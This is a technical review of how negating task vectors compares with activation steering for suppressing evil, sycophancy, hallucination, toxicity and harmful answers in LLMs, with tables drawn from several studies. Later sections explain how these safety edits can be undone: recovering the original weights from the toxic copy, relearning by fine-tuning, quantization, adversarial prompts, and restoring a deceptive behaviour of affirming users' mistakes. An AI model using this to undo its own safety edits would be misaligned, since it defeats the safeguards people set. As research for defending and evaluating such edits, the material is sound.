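Three groups have run negation and steering on the same model with the same test, and their results differ on which works better. Negation suppressed personality traits better in Llama, but the two methods were about even in Qwen. Steering removed more toxicity but did much more damage. For harmful answers, the better method depended on the model.

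### Suppressing a trait that the prompt asks for

Perin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested three traits, which were "evil", hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. For each trait, they paired 20 test questions with five system prompts that told the model to show the trait, and sampled ten answers to each of the 100 combinations.

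To get the task vectors, they fine-tuned copies of each model on its own answers that showed the trait, using rank-32 LoRA and also training the embedding table and output matrix. For steering, they subtracted a mean-difference vector at layer 16 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. Both vectors came from the same pool of generated answers, but the steering vector also used the answers without the trait.

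| Model and trait | Trait score, no edit | Steering | Task vector | GSM8K, steering | GSM8K, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
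| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 75.6 | 79.8 |

The task vector suppressed the trait more than steering did in five of the six cases, but only its lead on Llama is convincing. On Llama, the trait score averaged 22 after negation and 64 after steering. On Qwen, steering was slightly ahead on average, at 21 compared with 23, because it was clearly better on "evil" and only slightly worse on the other two traits. The hallucination scores on Qwen had a standard deviation of about 30 points across prompts. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 5 points could be due to chance.

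Neither method did much harm to general ability. Before any edit, Llama scored 77.1 percent on GSM8K and Qwen scored 78.5 percent. The largest loss on that test was 4.2 points, from steering against hallucination in Qwen. MMLU scores stayed within 1.3 points of the original. Steering made some answers less coherent. When the target was hallucination, Llama's coherence score fell from 90.7 to 80.5 with steering and to 87.2 with the task vector, even though steering had suppressed the trait much less.

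### Settings chosen for the opposite job

Perin and colleagues chose the settings that amplified a trait most when they added the vector, subject to an average coherence of at least 70. They then reversed the sign and used the same settings to suppress the trait, without searching for the settings that suppress it best.

This probably put steering at a disadvantage on Llama. In the amplification test, no system prompt asks for the trait, and the unedited model scores zero on "evil". The researchers tried steering coefficients up to 1.2 but settled on 0.8, presumably because larger values made the answers too incoherent. At 0.8, the "evil" score reached only 14.1. They then used the same coefficient, with its sign reversed, to counteract a prompt telling the model to be evil. But how much of the vector one can add before answers become incoherent is weak evidence of how much one can safely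 subtract.

For sycophancy in Llama, the chosen coefficient was 1.2, the largest they tried. Stronger steering might have worked better even at amplification.

There is some evidence that stronger steering would have suppressed more. When Perin and colleagues subtracted Llama's sycophancy vector along with its "evil" vector, the "evil" score fell from 58.7 to 31.8, and the GSM8K score fell from 74.9 to 71.7 percent. The two vectors probably point partly in the same direction, so adding the sycophancy vector was partly equivalent to subtracting more of the "evil" vector.

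The task vector had no tuned coefficient either. Perin and colleagues list none, so they seem to have subtracted the whole vector once. Subtracting it at full strength did surprisingly little damage, given that Lu, Isonuma and colleagues needed small coefficients on models of similar size. Perhaps training a copy of the model on its own answers changes it less than training it on hate speech from elsewhere.

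Steering also acted at only one layer, whereas the LoRA updates covered all of them. Perin and colleagues ran a test at layer 16 alone, but it compared steering with their training-free edit, the rank-one weight change built from a steering vector. They swept the coefficients and tried steering both at the layer's output and at the output of its attention module. The test doesn't show whether an ordinary task vector would keep its lead when restricted to one layer.

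### Three other weight edits in the same test

Perin and colleagues also tested contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025. It requires two fine-tuned copies, one trained on answers with the trait ($\theta_{+}$) and one on answers without it ($\theta_{-}$). The edit subtracts a multiple of the difference:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - k\,(\theta_{+} - \theta_{-})$$

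Changes that both copies share, such as those that encode the answer format, cancel out. A steering vector has the same advantage because it is computed from two sets of examples, but a plain task vector lacks it.

Steer2Edit uses no fine-tuning. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, compute a steering vector and use it to decide which attention heads and MLP neurons to change. For a component with output matrix $W_i$ and average input $\mu_i$, they measure how well its average output lines up with the steering vector $v$, and convert the result into an edit strength $\lambda_i$:

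$$g_i = \cos(v,\ W_i\mu_i), \qquad \lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\eta,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\eta)}$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\eta$ control the overall size of the edit and how many components it leaves alone. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.4$, a component with $g_i = 0.5$ gets a strength of 1, one with $g_i = -0.35$ gets −0.5, and one with $g_i = 0.1$ gets no edit. The weight change, with $\hat v$ as $v$ scaled to length one, is

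$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\frac{\hat v^{\top}W_i}{\lVert W_i^{\top}\hat v\rVert}$$

Steer2Edit's edit only rescales what each component already writes along $\hat v$, so it is a partial projection whose strength varies by component. Subtracting the edit weakens the components that push toward the trait and strengthens those that push against it. In Sun and colleagues' own experiments, which compared methods at equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering baseline by 17.2 percent on safety and 9.8 percent on truthfulness.

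Each cell below gives the trait score followed by the GSM8K score:

| Model and trait | Contrastive weight steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 1.6 / 77.2 | 0.1 / 77.1 | 0.5 / 76.7 |
| Llama, hallucination | 3.3 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 75.4 | 1.9 / 78.5 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 24.9 / 77.6 | 5.3 / 72.8 | 14.6 / 77.0 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 / 15.7 | 0.0 / 75.7 | 0.2 / 77.6 |
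| Qwen, hallucination | 0.0 / 74.6 | 34.3 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 72.6 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 5.8 / 80.4 | 3.7 / 72.7 | 3.1 / 78.7 |

Contrastive weight steering suppressed every trait more than the plain task vector did, but in two cases it destroyed the model's ability to solve word problems. MMLU accuracy fell by only 4.1 points in one case and 0.9 in the other, so it would have been a poor indicator of the damage. When Steer2Edit was applied to Qwen's hallucination trait, the coherence score was 0.1 out of 100 and MMLU accuracy was at chance level. The judge still gave that output a hallucination score of 34, so the trait score is meaningless in this case.

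The training-free edit was the most reliable of the three methods. It suppressed all six traits far more than steering did, and it lowered the GSM8K score by more than one point only once, by 5.9 points when suppressing hallucination in Qwen. The edit is made from the same kind of steering vector, so steering's weak results on Llama can't be due to a lack of information in the activations. A more likely cause is that Perin and colleagues applied the vector at one layer and at a strength chosen for amplification.

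The low trait scores may also exaggerate how much the models changed. Perin and colleagues tested the training-free edit on separate sets of questions designed to bring out sycophancy. The edit cut Llama's sycophancy score from 92.1 to 14.6 on their main test, but on the separate questions the score fell only from 95.3 to 92.1 for language technology, 91.2 to 88.2 for philosophy and 83.5 to 75.3 for politics. The edit evidently does much more to stop a model from playing a sycophantic character on request than to change how it normally treats a user's opinions. Nobody has tested the task vectors or the steering vectors on these questions, so either could do better or worse.

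### Subtracting three traits at once

To suppress several traits, one can add up their vectors and subtract the sum. Perin and colleagues did this with the settings from the single-trait tests:

| Model | Edit | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Llama | Steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
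| Llama | Task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| Llama | Training-free edits | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen | None | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen | Steering | 1.2 | 29.2 | 3.3 | 70.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen | Task vectors | 3.2 | 31.8 | 6.5 | 71.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen | Training-free edits | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 69.7 | 69.6 |

On Llama, task vectors suppressed all three traits more than steering did, but they also reduced GSM8K performance more. On Qwen, steering suppressed all three more and did far more damage. Since the method that suppressed more also did more damage on each model, the results seem to reflect how strongly each method was applied more than which method is better.

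With steering, Qwen lost 72 points on GSM8K but only about one on MMLU, so MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage. Its coherence scores also fell, to 58 on the "evil" prompts and 48 on the hallucination prompts.

Part of the extra damage comes from the size of the combined edit. The sum of three equal-length vectors is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times as long as each one if they are perpendicular, and three times as long if they are parallel. Trait vectors seem to overlap considerably: subtracting only the training-free edit for hallucination lowered Qwen's "evil" score from 69.9 to 0.02 and its sycophancy score from 64.7 to 6.6. When vectors overlap this much, subtracting each at full strength removes their shared part several times.

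The task vectors may also share general changes from training, since all three copies learned from answers in the same style. Plain subtraction adds these changes together, which could explain why Llama's hallucination score rose from 26.0 with one task vector to 44.7 with three. If the combined changes damage the model's knowledge, it is likely to make more things up, regardless of how inclined it is to do so.

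Robot-control models show a similar problem. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, negating one skill's vector reduced success on the target task to zero and left the control task at 100 percent. Negating two or more skills together destroyed this selectivity, and projecting the vectors to reduce interference between them did not restore it. The total size of the change also mattered. Using the average of two skill vectors left success rates of 90 and 100 percent, whereas using their sum, which is twice as long, cut them to 0 and 5 percent. The same average reduced both rates to zero when applied to a different starting model.

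On both models, the training-free edits suppressed all three traits more than steering or task vectors did. But Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 78.5 to 69.6 percent, a bigger loss than with task vectors. Llama's GSM8K score held up, but the coherence of its answers to the sycophancy prompts fell from 89.5 to 61.1. For every method, the researchers kept the single-trait coefficients in the combined edits, although three overlapping vectors should need less of each.

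### Toxic text on LLaMA2-7B

Wang and colleagues compared their method, Model Surgery, with negation and steering on LLaMA2-7B. For the steering baseline, they subtracted the direction of a toxicity probe from the activations after the last layer, as Lee and colleagues had done. They also tried an approach by Geva and colleagues that switches on selected MLP neurons to promote safe words.

| Edit | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control average | WikiText perplexity |
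|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Subtracting the probe direction | 53.5 | 15.9 | 21.6 | 7.76 |
| Switching on safe neurons | 71.9 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 6.84 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 | 6.53 |

Steering by subtracting the probe direction removed far more toxicity on ToxiGen than the plain task vector, which had left the score at 73.1, but it lowered the control average by 14 points. Accuracy on the BBH reasoning tasks fell from 39.0 to 15.7 percent, and the multilingual question-answering score fell from 48.1 to 21.3. The two methods are easier to compare on RealToxicityPrompts, where they reduced toxicity to almost the same level. The task vector left a toxicity score of 17.3 there and a control average of 31.5, about ten points higher than with steering. WikiText perplexity did not reflect this difference in ability, at 7.69 for the task vector and 7.76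 for steering.

Steering may not always reduce a model's ability this much. Wang and colleagues describe how they chose the number of training passes for the task vector, but they don't give the steering baseline's coefficient or describe tuning it. Subtracting a fixed vector at the last layer also penalizes the same words in every text, even in a math problem or a question in Finnish. A smaller coefficient, or a method that steers only toxic text, might have preserved much more of the model's ability. Damirchi and colleagues reprint the same baseline scores in their comparison, so the steering result still comes from only one experiment.

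Model Surgery uses the probe to change weights. In each MLP, a gate controls how much each neuron contributes to the output. The gate multiplies the incoming activation by a row of weights, and the neuron switches on when the result is positive. Wang and colleagues look for neurons that toxic text tends to leave off, meaning that their gate rows point away from the toxic direction $p$. They pick 16,384 of the model's 352,256 gate rows and add a multiple of the toxic direction to each:

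$$w_i' = w_i + \alpha p$$

Adding a toxic direction can reduce toxicity because it only changes when the neuron switches on. Suppose $p = (1, 0)$, $w_i = (-0.5, 1)$ and $\alpha = 1.08$, the value Wang and colleagues used, so the edited row is $(0.58, 1)$. For a toxic activation of $(2, 0)$, the gate's input rises from −1 to 1.16 and the neuron switches on. For a harmless activation of $(0, 1)$, the input stays at 1. The edit therefore activates neurons that are normally inactive when the model writes toxic text, and their output pushes the model away from such text.

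Wang and colleagues found that the edit made toxic prompts activate many more of the edited neurons but left the number activated by math prompts about the same. The average activations for the control tasks were nearly perpendicular to the toxic direction, which would explain why performance on those tasks dropped so little.

They also changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the probe with a random direction gave a ToxiGen score of 76.9, close to the unedited model's. Using the probe direction with random gate rows left ToxiGen at 74.5 but lowered RealToxicityPrompts to 15.0. Choosing the right neurons was therefore essential for reducing the implicit prejudice in ToxiGen but mattered less for openly toxic text. Selecting the neurons most aligned with toxicity and subtracting the probe direction from their gates, which seems the more obvious approach, left ToxiGen at 79.9.

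The method also worked on Mistral-7B, where the ToxiGen score fell from 83.1 to 32.5 while the control average fell by half a point. On LLaMA2-70B, the ToxiGen score fell only from 84.2 to 67.7, but the RealToxicityPrompts score fell from 43.5 to 11.8.

The ToxiGen prompts in this test list several hateful statements about a group and leave the model to add another. Some of the edited model's continuations are sensible, such as a statement that Native Americans are the original people of the land. Others are harmless only because they have no meaningful content, including a claim that a car ride to China takes ten minutes. Both kinds count as successes when outputs are scored only for toxicity.

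Model Surgery and the training-free edit of Perin and colleagues both take a direction from the activations and write it into a limited set of weights, where its effect depends on the input. Each did better than plain negation and plain steering in its own experiment, but its inventors ran that experiment and tuned the baselines less carefully or for another purpose.

### Harmful answers from chat models and fine-tuned models

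In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for committing a crime. They tested the models on five sets of 200 to 1,960 questions each and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

For the task vector, they fine-tuned all the weights of a copy of the model on harmful questions with harmful answers. For steering, they paired about 30 of the same questions with a safe and a harmful answer each and recorded the activations at the last token. The steering vector is the first principal direction of the differences between the paired activations, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. They added this vector toward the safe side at every layer and token, which is the same as subtracting a harmful direction, and then rescaled each activation to its original length.

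The experiments also included a trimmed task vector, which keeps the 10 percent of weight changes with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. If ten weights changed and the largest change in magnitude was −0.20, only that change would remain. The full method, Safety Arithmetic, subtracts the trimmed vector, computes the steering vector on the edited model and then steers that model.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the five question sets:

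| Model | Original | Whole task vector | Trimmed task vector | Steering | Trimmed plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.3 | 25.9 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.1 | 55.1 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 30.3 |
| WizardMath | 71.7 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 73.3 | 33.5 |
| LlamaMath | 47.3 | 31.4 | 21.1 | 37.2 | 14.9 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 77.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 74.4 | 47.4 |

On the two chat models, the whole task vector made nine of ten scores slightly worse, while steering improved all ten. Some improvements were tiny. On one set of 200 questions, for example, steering reduced Llama's harmful answers from 17 to 16.

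The ranking of the two methods reversed on WizardMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics. Negating the whole task vector cut harmful answers by more than 20 points, while steering made three of the five scores worse. Negation also beat steering on LlamaMath and on the coding model EvolCodeAlpaca.

Steering worked better on models that still refused fairly often. It lowered the average by 7 to 10 points on the three models that started below 55 percent, and by 3 points or not at all on the two that started above 70. Perhaps steering can only strengthen a tendency to refuse that the model already has. Five models are too few to establish this, and the researchers used a steering coefficient of 0.12 for all of them, which may have been too small for some.

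The failure of the whole task vector on chat models is harder to explain. These models had less harmful behavior to remove, but that can't be the only reason, because Mistral gave harmful answers to more than half the questions. Another experiment by Hazra and colleagues suggests that subtracting the whole vector changed too much. They first inserted a single new fact into Llama-2-7B-Chat, which raised its average to 29.2 percent. They then restricted the task vector to the layer they had edited and its two neighbors. Subtracting this restricted vector, even without trimming, appears to have lowered the average to 18.5 percent, whereas subtracting the vector from every layer of the ordinary chat model did not help.

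### What trimming and combining add

Trimming the vector halved the share of harmful answers on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the whole vector had failed, but made no real difference on WizardMath or EvolCodeAlpaca. Hazra and colleagues also found that MMLU scores fell substantially as they kept more of the vector, so they settled on keeping 10 percent.

The strength of the edit may have differed between the trimmed and whole vectors, so the comparison doesn't establish that the small changes are mostly noise. The researchers multiplied the harm vector by 2 to 3, and they don't say whether they used the same coefficient for the whole vector. If the weight changes follow a bell curve, the largest 10 percent contain about 44 percent of the vector's squared length, which makes the trimmed vector about two thirds as long as the whole one. Multiplied by 2 to 3, the trimmed vector would be 1.3 to 2 times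 as long as the whole vector subtracted once, so changing fewer weights doesn't necessarily make the edit smaller.

The combined method had the lowest share of harmful answers for every model and question set. On WizardMath, steering alone did not help, but applying it after the trimmed subtraction cut the average share of harmful answers from 51.4 to 33.5 percent. The weight edit may have brought many answers close to a refusal, so that a small further change was enough to make the model refuse. The researchers also recomputed the steering vector on the edited model, so it differed from the vector used in steering alone.

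The combined edit reduced general ability only slightly. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.9 to 45.6 percent on Llama and from 62.0 to 60.1 percent on Mistral, and WizardMath lost one point on GSM8K. The trimmed subtraction alone gave almost the same MMLU scores as the combination, so steering added almost nothing to the loss. Llama also refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, with refusals falling from 17.8 to 8.7 percent. Hazra and colleagues do not report such figures for the whole task vector or for steering alone, so their comparison of the two covers only how much each removed.

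Some of the same researchers later kept one half of this method and replaced the other. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, still subtract a trimmed harm vector, but they no longer steer the activations. They train a second language model to prefer responses that are empathetic, sensitive, non-judgmental, truthful and helpful, with weights that the user can set. At each token, they multiply the edited model's probabilities by a power of the second model's probabilities:

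$$p(t) \propto p_{\text{edited}}(t)\; p_{\text{reward}}(t)^{1/\beta}$$

The aim has also changed, from refusing harmful requests to answering people in distress helpfully and safely. A single steering vector would have trouble balancing five goals that can conflict, so the replacement isn't evidence that steering is worse at preventing harmful answers.

### Why the rankings disagree

The three experiments gave "negation" and "steering" quite different forms:

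| Experiment | Task vector | Steering vector | How the researchers set the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perin and colleagues | LoRA copy trained on the model's own answers | Mean difference, one layer | Best steering coefficient for amplification, then reversed |
| Wang and colleagues | Copy trained on toxic web comments | Probe direction, last layer | Chose the number of training passes for the task vector, no details for steering |
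| Hazra and colleagues | Fully fine-tuned copy trained on harmful answers | Principal direction, every layer | No systematic search |

The choice of coefficient alone could produce many of the disagreements. With both methods, a larger coefficient removes more of a behavior and does more damage, so a comparison at one coefficient each can favor either method. Hazra and colleagues write that they did no hyperparameter search and that better settings could improve their results, although they also say they chose their values empirically. A larger coefficient might change both their weak steering result on WizardMath and the weak steering results on Llama in the trait experiment.

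The targets also place different demands on a method. A system prompt that demands an evil character affects the whole answer, so an edit has to counteract it at every token. Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends mostly on how its answer begins, and in many chat models a single activation direction controls refusal, which makes this target well suited to steering. Either method can be less effective on ToxiGen because the training comments are abusive, while the prejudice in ToxiGen is politely worded.

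Results differed between models even with the same target and procedure. Steering beat the task vector on "evil" in Qwen but lost by 50 points in Llama. Perin and colleagues chose the steering coefficients separately for each model, and the strength of a given coefficient's effect depends on the length of the steering vector relative to the activations. They don't report this relative length, so we can't tell whether Qwen is easier to steer or was simply steered more strongly.

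A fairer test would vary both coefficients over a wide range on the suppression task itself and choose the final values using separate questions. It would then compare how much of the behavior remains at equal GSM8K and coherence scores. None of the three experiments does this for ordinary task and steering vectors.

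## Permanence, reversibility and cost

Every copy of a negated model carries the edit. The operator has to apply steering every time the model runs, so it is easier to adjust but also easier to lose. Steering suppresses a behavior without erasing it, because the weights don't change. Negation probably does the same, but the evidence is indirect, since nobody seems to have published a test that tries to bring the behavior back with further training.

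### What each method costs

Most of the compute for negation goes into fine-tuning the copy, though a short run may be enough. Ilharco and colleagues saved task vectors partway through fine-tuning on two image tasks and found that adding the vectors from a few hundred steps in worked about as well as adding the final ones. But they did not repeat this test for subtraction, and Wang and colleagues found that longer training on LLaMA2-7B generally produced toxic vectors that removed more toxicity.

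A task vector can be subtracted only from a model with the same architecture, because each entry is subtracted from the corresponding weight. In all the experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, the models also shared their starting weights. A developer who moves to a new base model therefore has to fine-tune a new copy on toxic text. A steering vector also has to be recomputed, but this only requires running the new model on the examples.

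Once the vector exists, steering adds very little arithmetic. Subtracting it at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 subtractions per token, compared with about eight billion multiplications for the rest of the model. Access to the activations is a harder requirement, because a customer who reaches a model only through a text interface can't change them.

| | Negated task vector | Steering with a fixed vector |
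|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Fine-tune a copy on the unwanted behavior | Run the model over two sets of examples |
| Storage, 8 billion weights at 16 bits | 16 GB for the edited model | 8 KB per steered layer |
| Extra work per token | None | Negligible |
| Changing the strength | Make a new set of weights | Change one number |
| Running the saved weights elsewhere | The edit remains | The edit is gone |

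LoRA reduces some of these differences, because an operator can store the negated update as a separate file and load it for only some requests, with a little extra computation. Folding a steering projection into the weights also reduces them, because the edit then adds no computation when the model runs and is included in every copy of the weights.

### Recovering the original model

Setting the steering coefficient to zero gives back the original model. Negation is just as reversible for anyone who kept the task vector. Even someone who has only the edited model and the toxic copy can recover the original weights by rearranging the formula for negation:

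$$\theta_{\text{pre}} = \frac{\theta_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}}}{1+\lambda}$$

In the earlier example, the edited weight was 0.44, the fine-tuned weight was 0.62 and $\lambda$ was 0.5, so the original weight was $(0.44 + 0.31)/1.5 = 0.50$. A developer who publishes an edited model should therefore keep the toxic copy private.

Without the copy, one would have to train the behavior back in. Suppose that the toxic copy came from a single gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on toxic text. Then $\tau = -\eta g$, and the negated model has weights $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\eta g$. One more step on the same text, with learning rate $\lambda\eta$, gives

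$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\eta\,g - \lambda\eta\,g'$$

where $g'$ is the gradient at the edited weights. If $g'$ is close to $g$, the model is back where it started. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradient changes along the way, so this is only a rough guide. It does suggest that undoing a negation need not take more training than building the vector did.

A relearning test would check this by briefly fine-tuning the edited model, usually on a few examples of what was removed, and measuring the behavior again. The published tests of negation measure behavior only right after the edit. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) finds that even at that point, fine-tuning a model on harmful data and negating the result leaves some of the harmful knowledge in place.

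Deleting particular training records is a separate problem from removing a skill or toxicity. Tang and colleagues tried to make an image classifier forget random subsets of its training images, and no method they tested reproduced a model retrained without those images. Their own method subtracts what a set of examples has in common, and a random subset has little in common. Task vector negation seems likely to have the same limitation. This limitation matters for the legal motive that Ilharco and colleagues give for negation, because a request to delete personal data concerns specific records.

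### What further training does to other edits

Relearning tests on other ways of editing weights are mostly discouraging. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods cut accuracy on the unwanted questions to below 40 percent (guessing would give about 35). For most of them, one pass of training on similar questions raised accuracy above 45 percent, and five passes raised it to around 50. With the projection-based method the paper introduces, accuracy stayed below 40 percent. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that training on material similar to the forgotten material undoes an edit more than training on unrelated material does.

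*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tested unlearning on a behavior instead of facts. Its two 32-billion-parameter models answered correctly when asked neutrally, but would affirm a user's mistake when a system prompt told them to please the user. Unlearning removed almost all of this behavior, but ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive answers could restore most of it. The same steps had much less effect on questions where the original model had not affirmed the mistake. This means the fine-tuning mostly restored the old behavior instead of teaching a new one, so the old behavior must have survived unlearning in some form.

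At least one method, JensUn, is a counterexample. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that a model treated with it answered 3 percent of the forgotten questions correctly, even after fine-tuning on unrelated text. In a harsher test, accuracy on three held-out topics was 5 percent after 200 relearning steps and 15 percent after 1,000. But these results are for facts, which a model can't easily guess once they are gone, and rudeness is much easier to teach again.

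The closest test for steering is an August 2026 study by Glass and colleagues, who wrote steering edits into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. One edit suppressed refusals, which the models had learned earlier. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, which included a few refusals, this edit had lost 69 percent of its effect on average. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, it had lost 2 percent. But fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.8 percent of the weight change. Training had apparently given the models another way to refuse, so an edit that remains in the weights may no longer work.

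*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) is compatible with the previous finding, although it seems to contradict it. It examines negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less probable, and treats the resulting weight change as a task vector. It attributes the return of the forgotten knowledge to a misalignment of that vector after fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning adds a change equal in length to the edit and perpendicular to it, the total change points 45 degrees away from the edit even though the edit is still fully present.

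An operator who controls the weights can also reapply an edit after each round of training. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested this with K-FADE, which computes a weight update that makes unwanted text less probable while changing other predictions as little as possible. Fine-tuning weakened the effect, but adding the stored update again often worked on the fine-tuned model. A stored task vector might serve the same purpose. The risk is subtracting too much, because a second subtraction doubles the first if it is still in the weights.

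This repair won't work for a full projection, since projecting twice is the same as projecting once:

$$(I - dd^{\top})(I - dd^{\top}) = I - dd^{\top}$$

If fine-tuning has put almost nothing back along $d$, the second projection removes almost nothing. The operator would need to compute a new direction from the fine-tuned model. Glass and colleagues therefore recommend steering during generation wherever the software allows it.

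### Training the weights against toxic representations

Two 2026 studies try to remove toxicity more thoroughly by training a model until its activations no longer show the usual signs of it. Neither reports results for a negated task vector, but both are relevant to how much a single vector can achieve.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, first tried a variant of representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes a model's activations on unwanted text toward a random vector. This objective was made for unlearning hazardous knowledge, and when applied to toxic text it lowered toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent.

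They then trained a linear probe for toxicity at each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means an angle of more than 60 degrees, though the late layers agreed better. Their new objective therefore uses a separate direction $p_i$ for each chosen layer $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \sum_i \big(h_i^{\top} p_i\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text. The loss is zero when every activation is perpendicular to its layer's toxic direction. A second term keeps activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values. Training nine layers this way lowered toxicity by 6 to 24 percent across four models with seven or eight billion weights. Each run took about an hour on up to four GPUs. On Llama, training only one or two layers barely changed toxicity.

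The low similarities may overstate how much the toxic direction changes between layers. Many directions can separate the same two sets of texts, so two probes trained on different samples might disagree even at the same layer. Still, the result is a reason not to compute a direction at one layer and project it out of all of them. An ordinary task vector avoids this problem because it has a separate change for every layer. The result is a weaker argument against steering at a single layer. Cho and colleagues got their best results at the last layer, where no later layer can restore the toxicity. Atil and colleagues did not test whether toxicity returns after further training.

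Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, did run that test. Their method, REPO, uses 24,576 prompts, each with one toxic and one harmless continuation. A small network called a discriminator looks at the activation for each token and tries to tell which kind of continuation it came from. The language model trains against it, with the loss

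$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

The first term grows when the model's predictions on harmless text move away from the original's. The second is the discriminator's error, which the model is trained to increase. If training succeeds, toxic and harmless continuations look the same at that layer.

In the relearning test, each edited model was fine-tuned on ten toxic examples for three passes. The table gives toxicity on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, where the original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and the original Gemma-2B scored 0.486. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor the harmless continuation in each pair. Circuit breakers, another method, retrains activations.

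| Method | GPT-2 Medium, edited | After relearning | Gemma-2B, edited | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

On GPT-2 Medium, ten examples brought back 29 percent of the toxicity that REPO had removed and 46 percent of what DPO had removed. On Gemma-2B, the figures were 15 and 25 percent. REPO had a larger advantage against adversarial prompts, which an algorithm optimizes to draw out the removed behavior. These prompts raised DPO's toxicity score on GPT-2 Medium from 0.224 to 0.660, but raised REPO's only to 0.208. MMLU accuracy on Gemma-2B stayed at about 42 percent.

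So REPO makes toxicity harder to recover, though "erasure" in its name is too strong. Some of the increase after fine-tuning must be newly learned toxicity, because two of the scores ended up above the original model's. The test lacks a control that fine-tunes the unedited models on the same ten examples, which would show how much. The paper describes a steering baseline but reports no robustness results for it, so we can't tell whether toxicity is harder to recover after REPO than after steering.

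In an ablation on GPT-2 Small, Sepahvand and colleagues replaced the two-layer discriminator with a linear one, which can detect toxicity only along a single direction. Toxicity fell from 0.512 to 0.240, compared with 0.191 for the full version. Making toxic text undetectable to a linear probe therefore achieved most of the reduction, but missed something that the two-layer discriminator could detect.

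Writing a single steering vector into the weights may also produce an edit that is easy to undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most unlearning methods change activations mainly along their dominant directions, and that relearning reverses those changes much more easily than changes along minor ones. A mean-difference vector probably lies largely along dominant directions, because it captures the most obvious difference between two sets of text. A task vector spreads over many more directions, but no one has tested whether that makes its edit harder to reverse.

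### Releasing a model with open weights

A developer who wants to publish a model that rarely insults people needs an edit saved in the model file, such as a negated task vector or a projection folded into the weights. Either can lower the rate of toxic text for people who use the model without modifying it, but the developer needs to check what else the edit damages.

Many users will then compress the model by quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser scale. Glass and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization restored knowledge that a model was supposed to have forgotten, and warn that it could affect steering edits in the same way. Small edits are the most likely to be lost. If the scale has steps of 0.1, an original weight of 0.52 and an edited weight of 0.47 both become 0.5, which erases the edit. Negation often has to use a small coefficient, which keeps its edits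 small, so the developer should measure toxicity on the quantized versions too.

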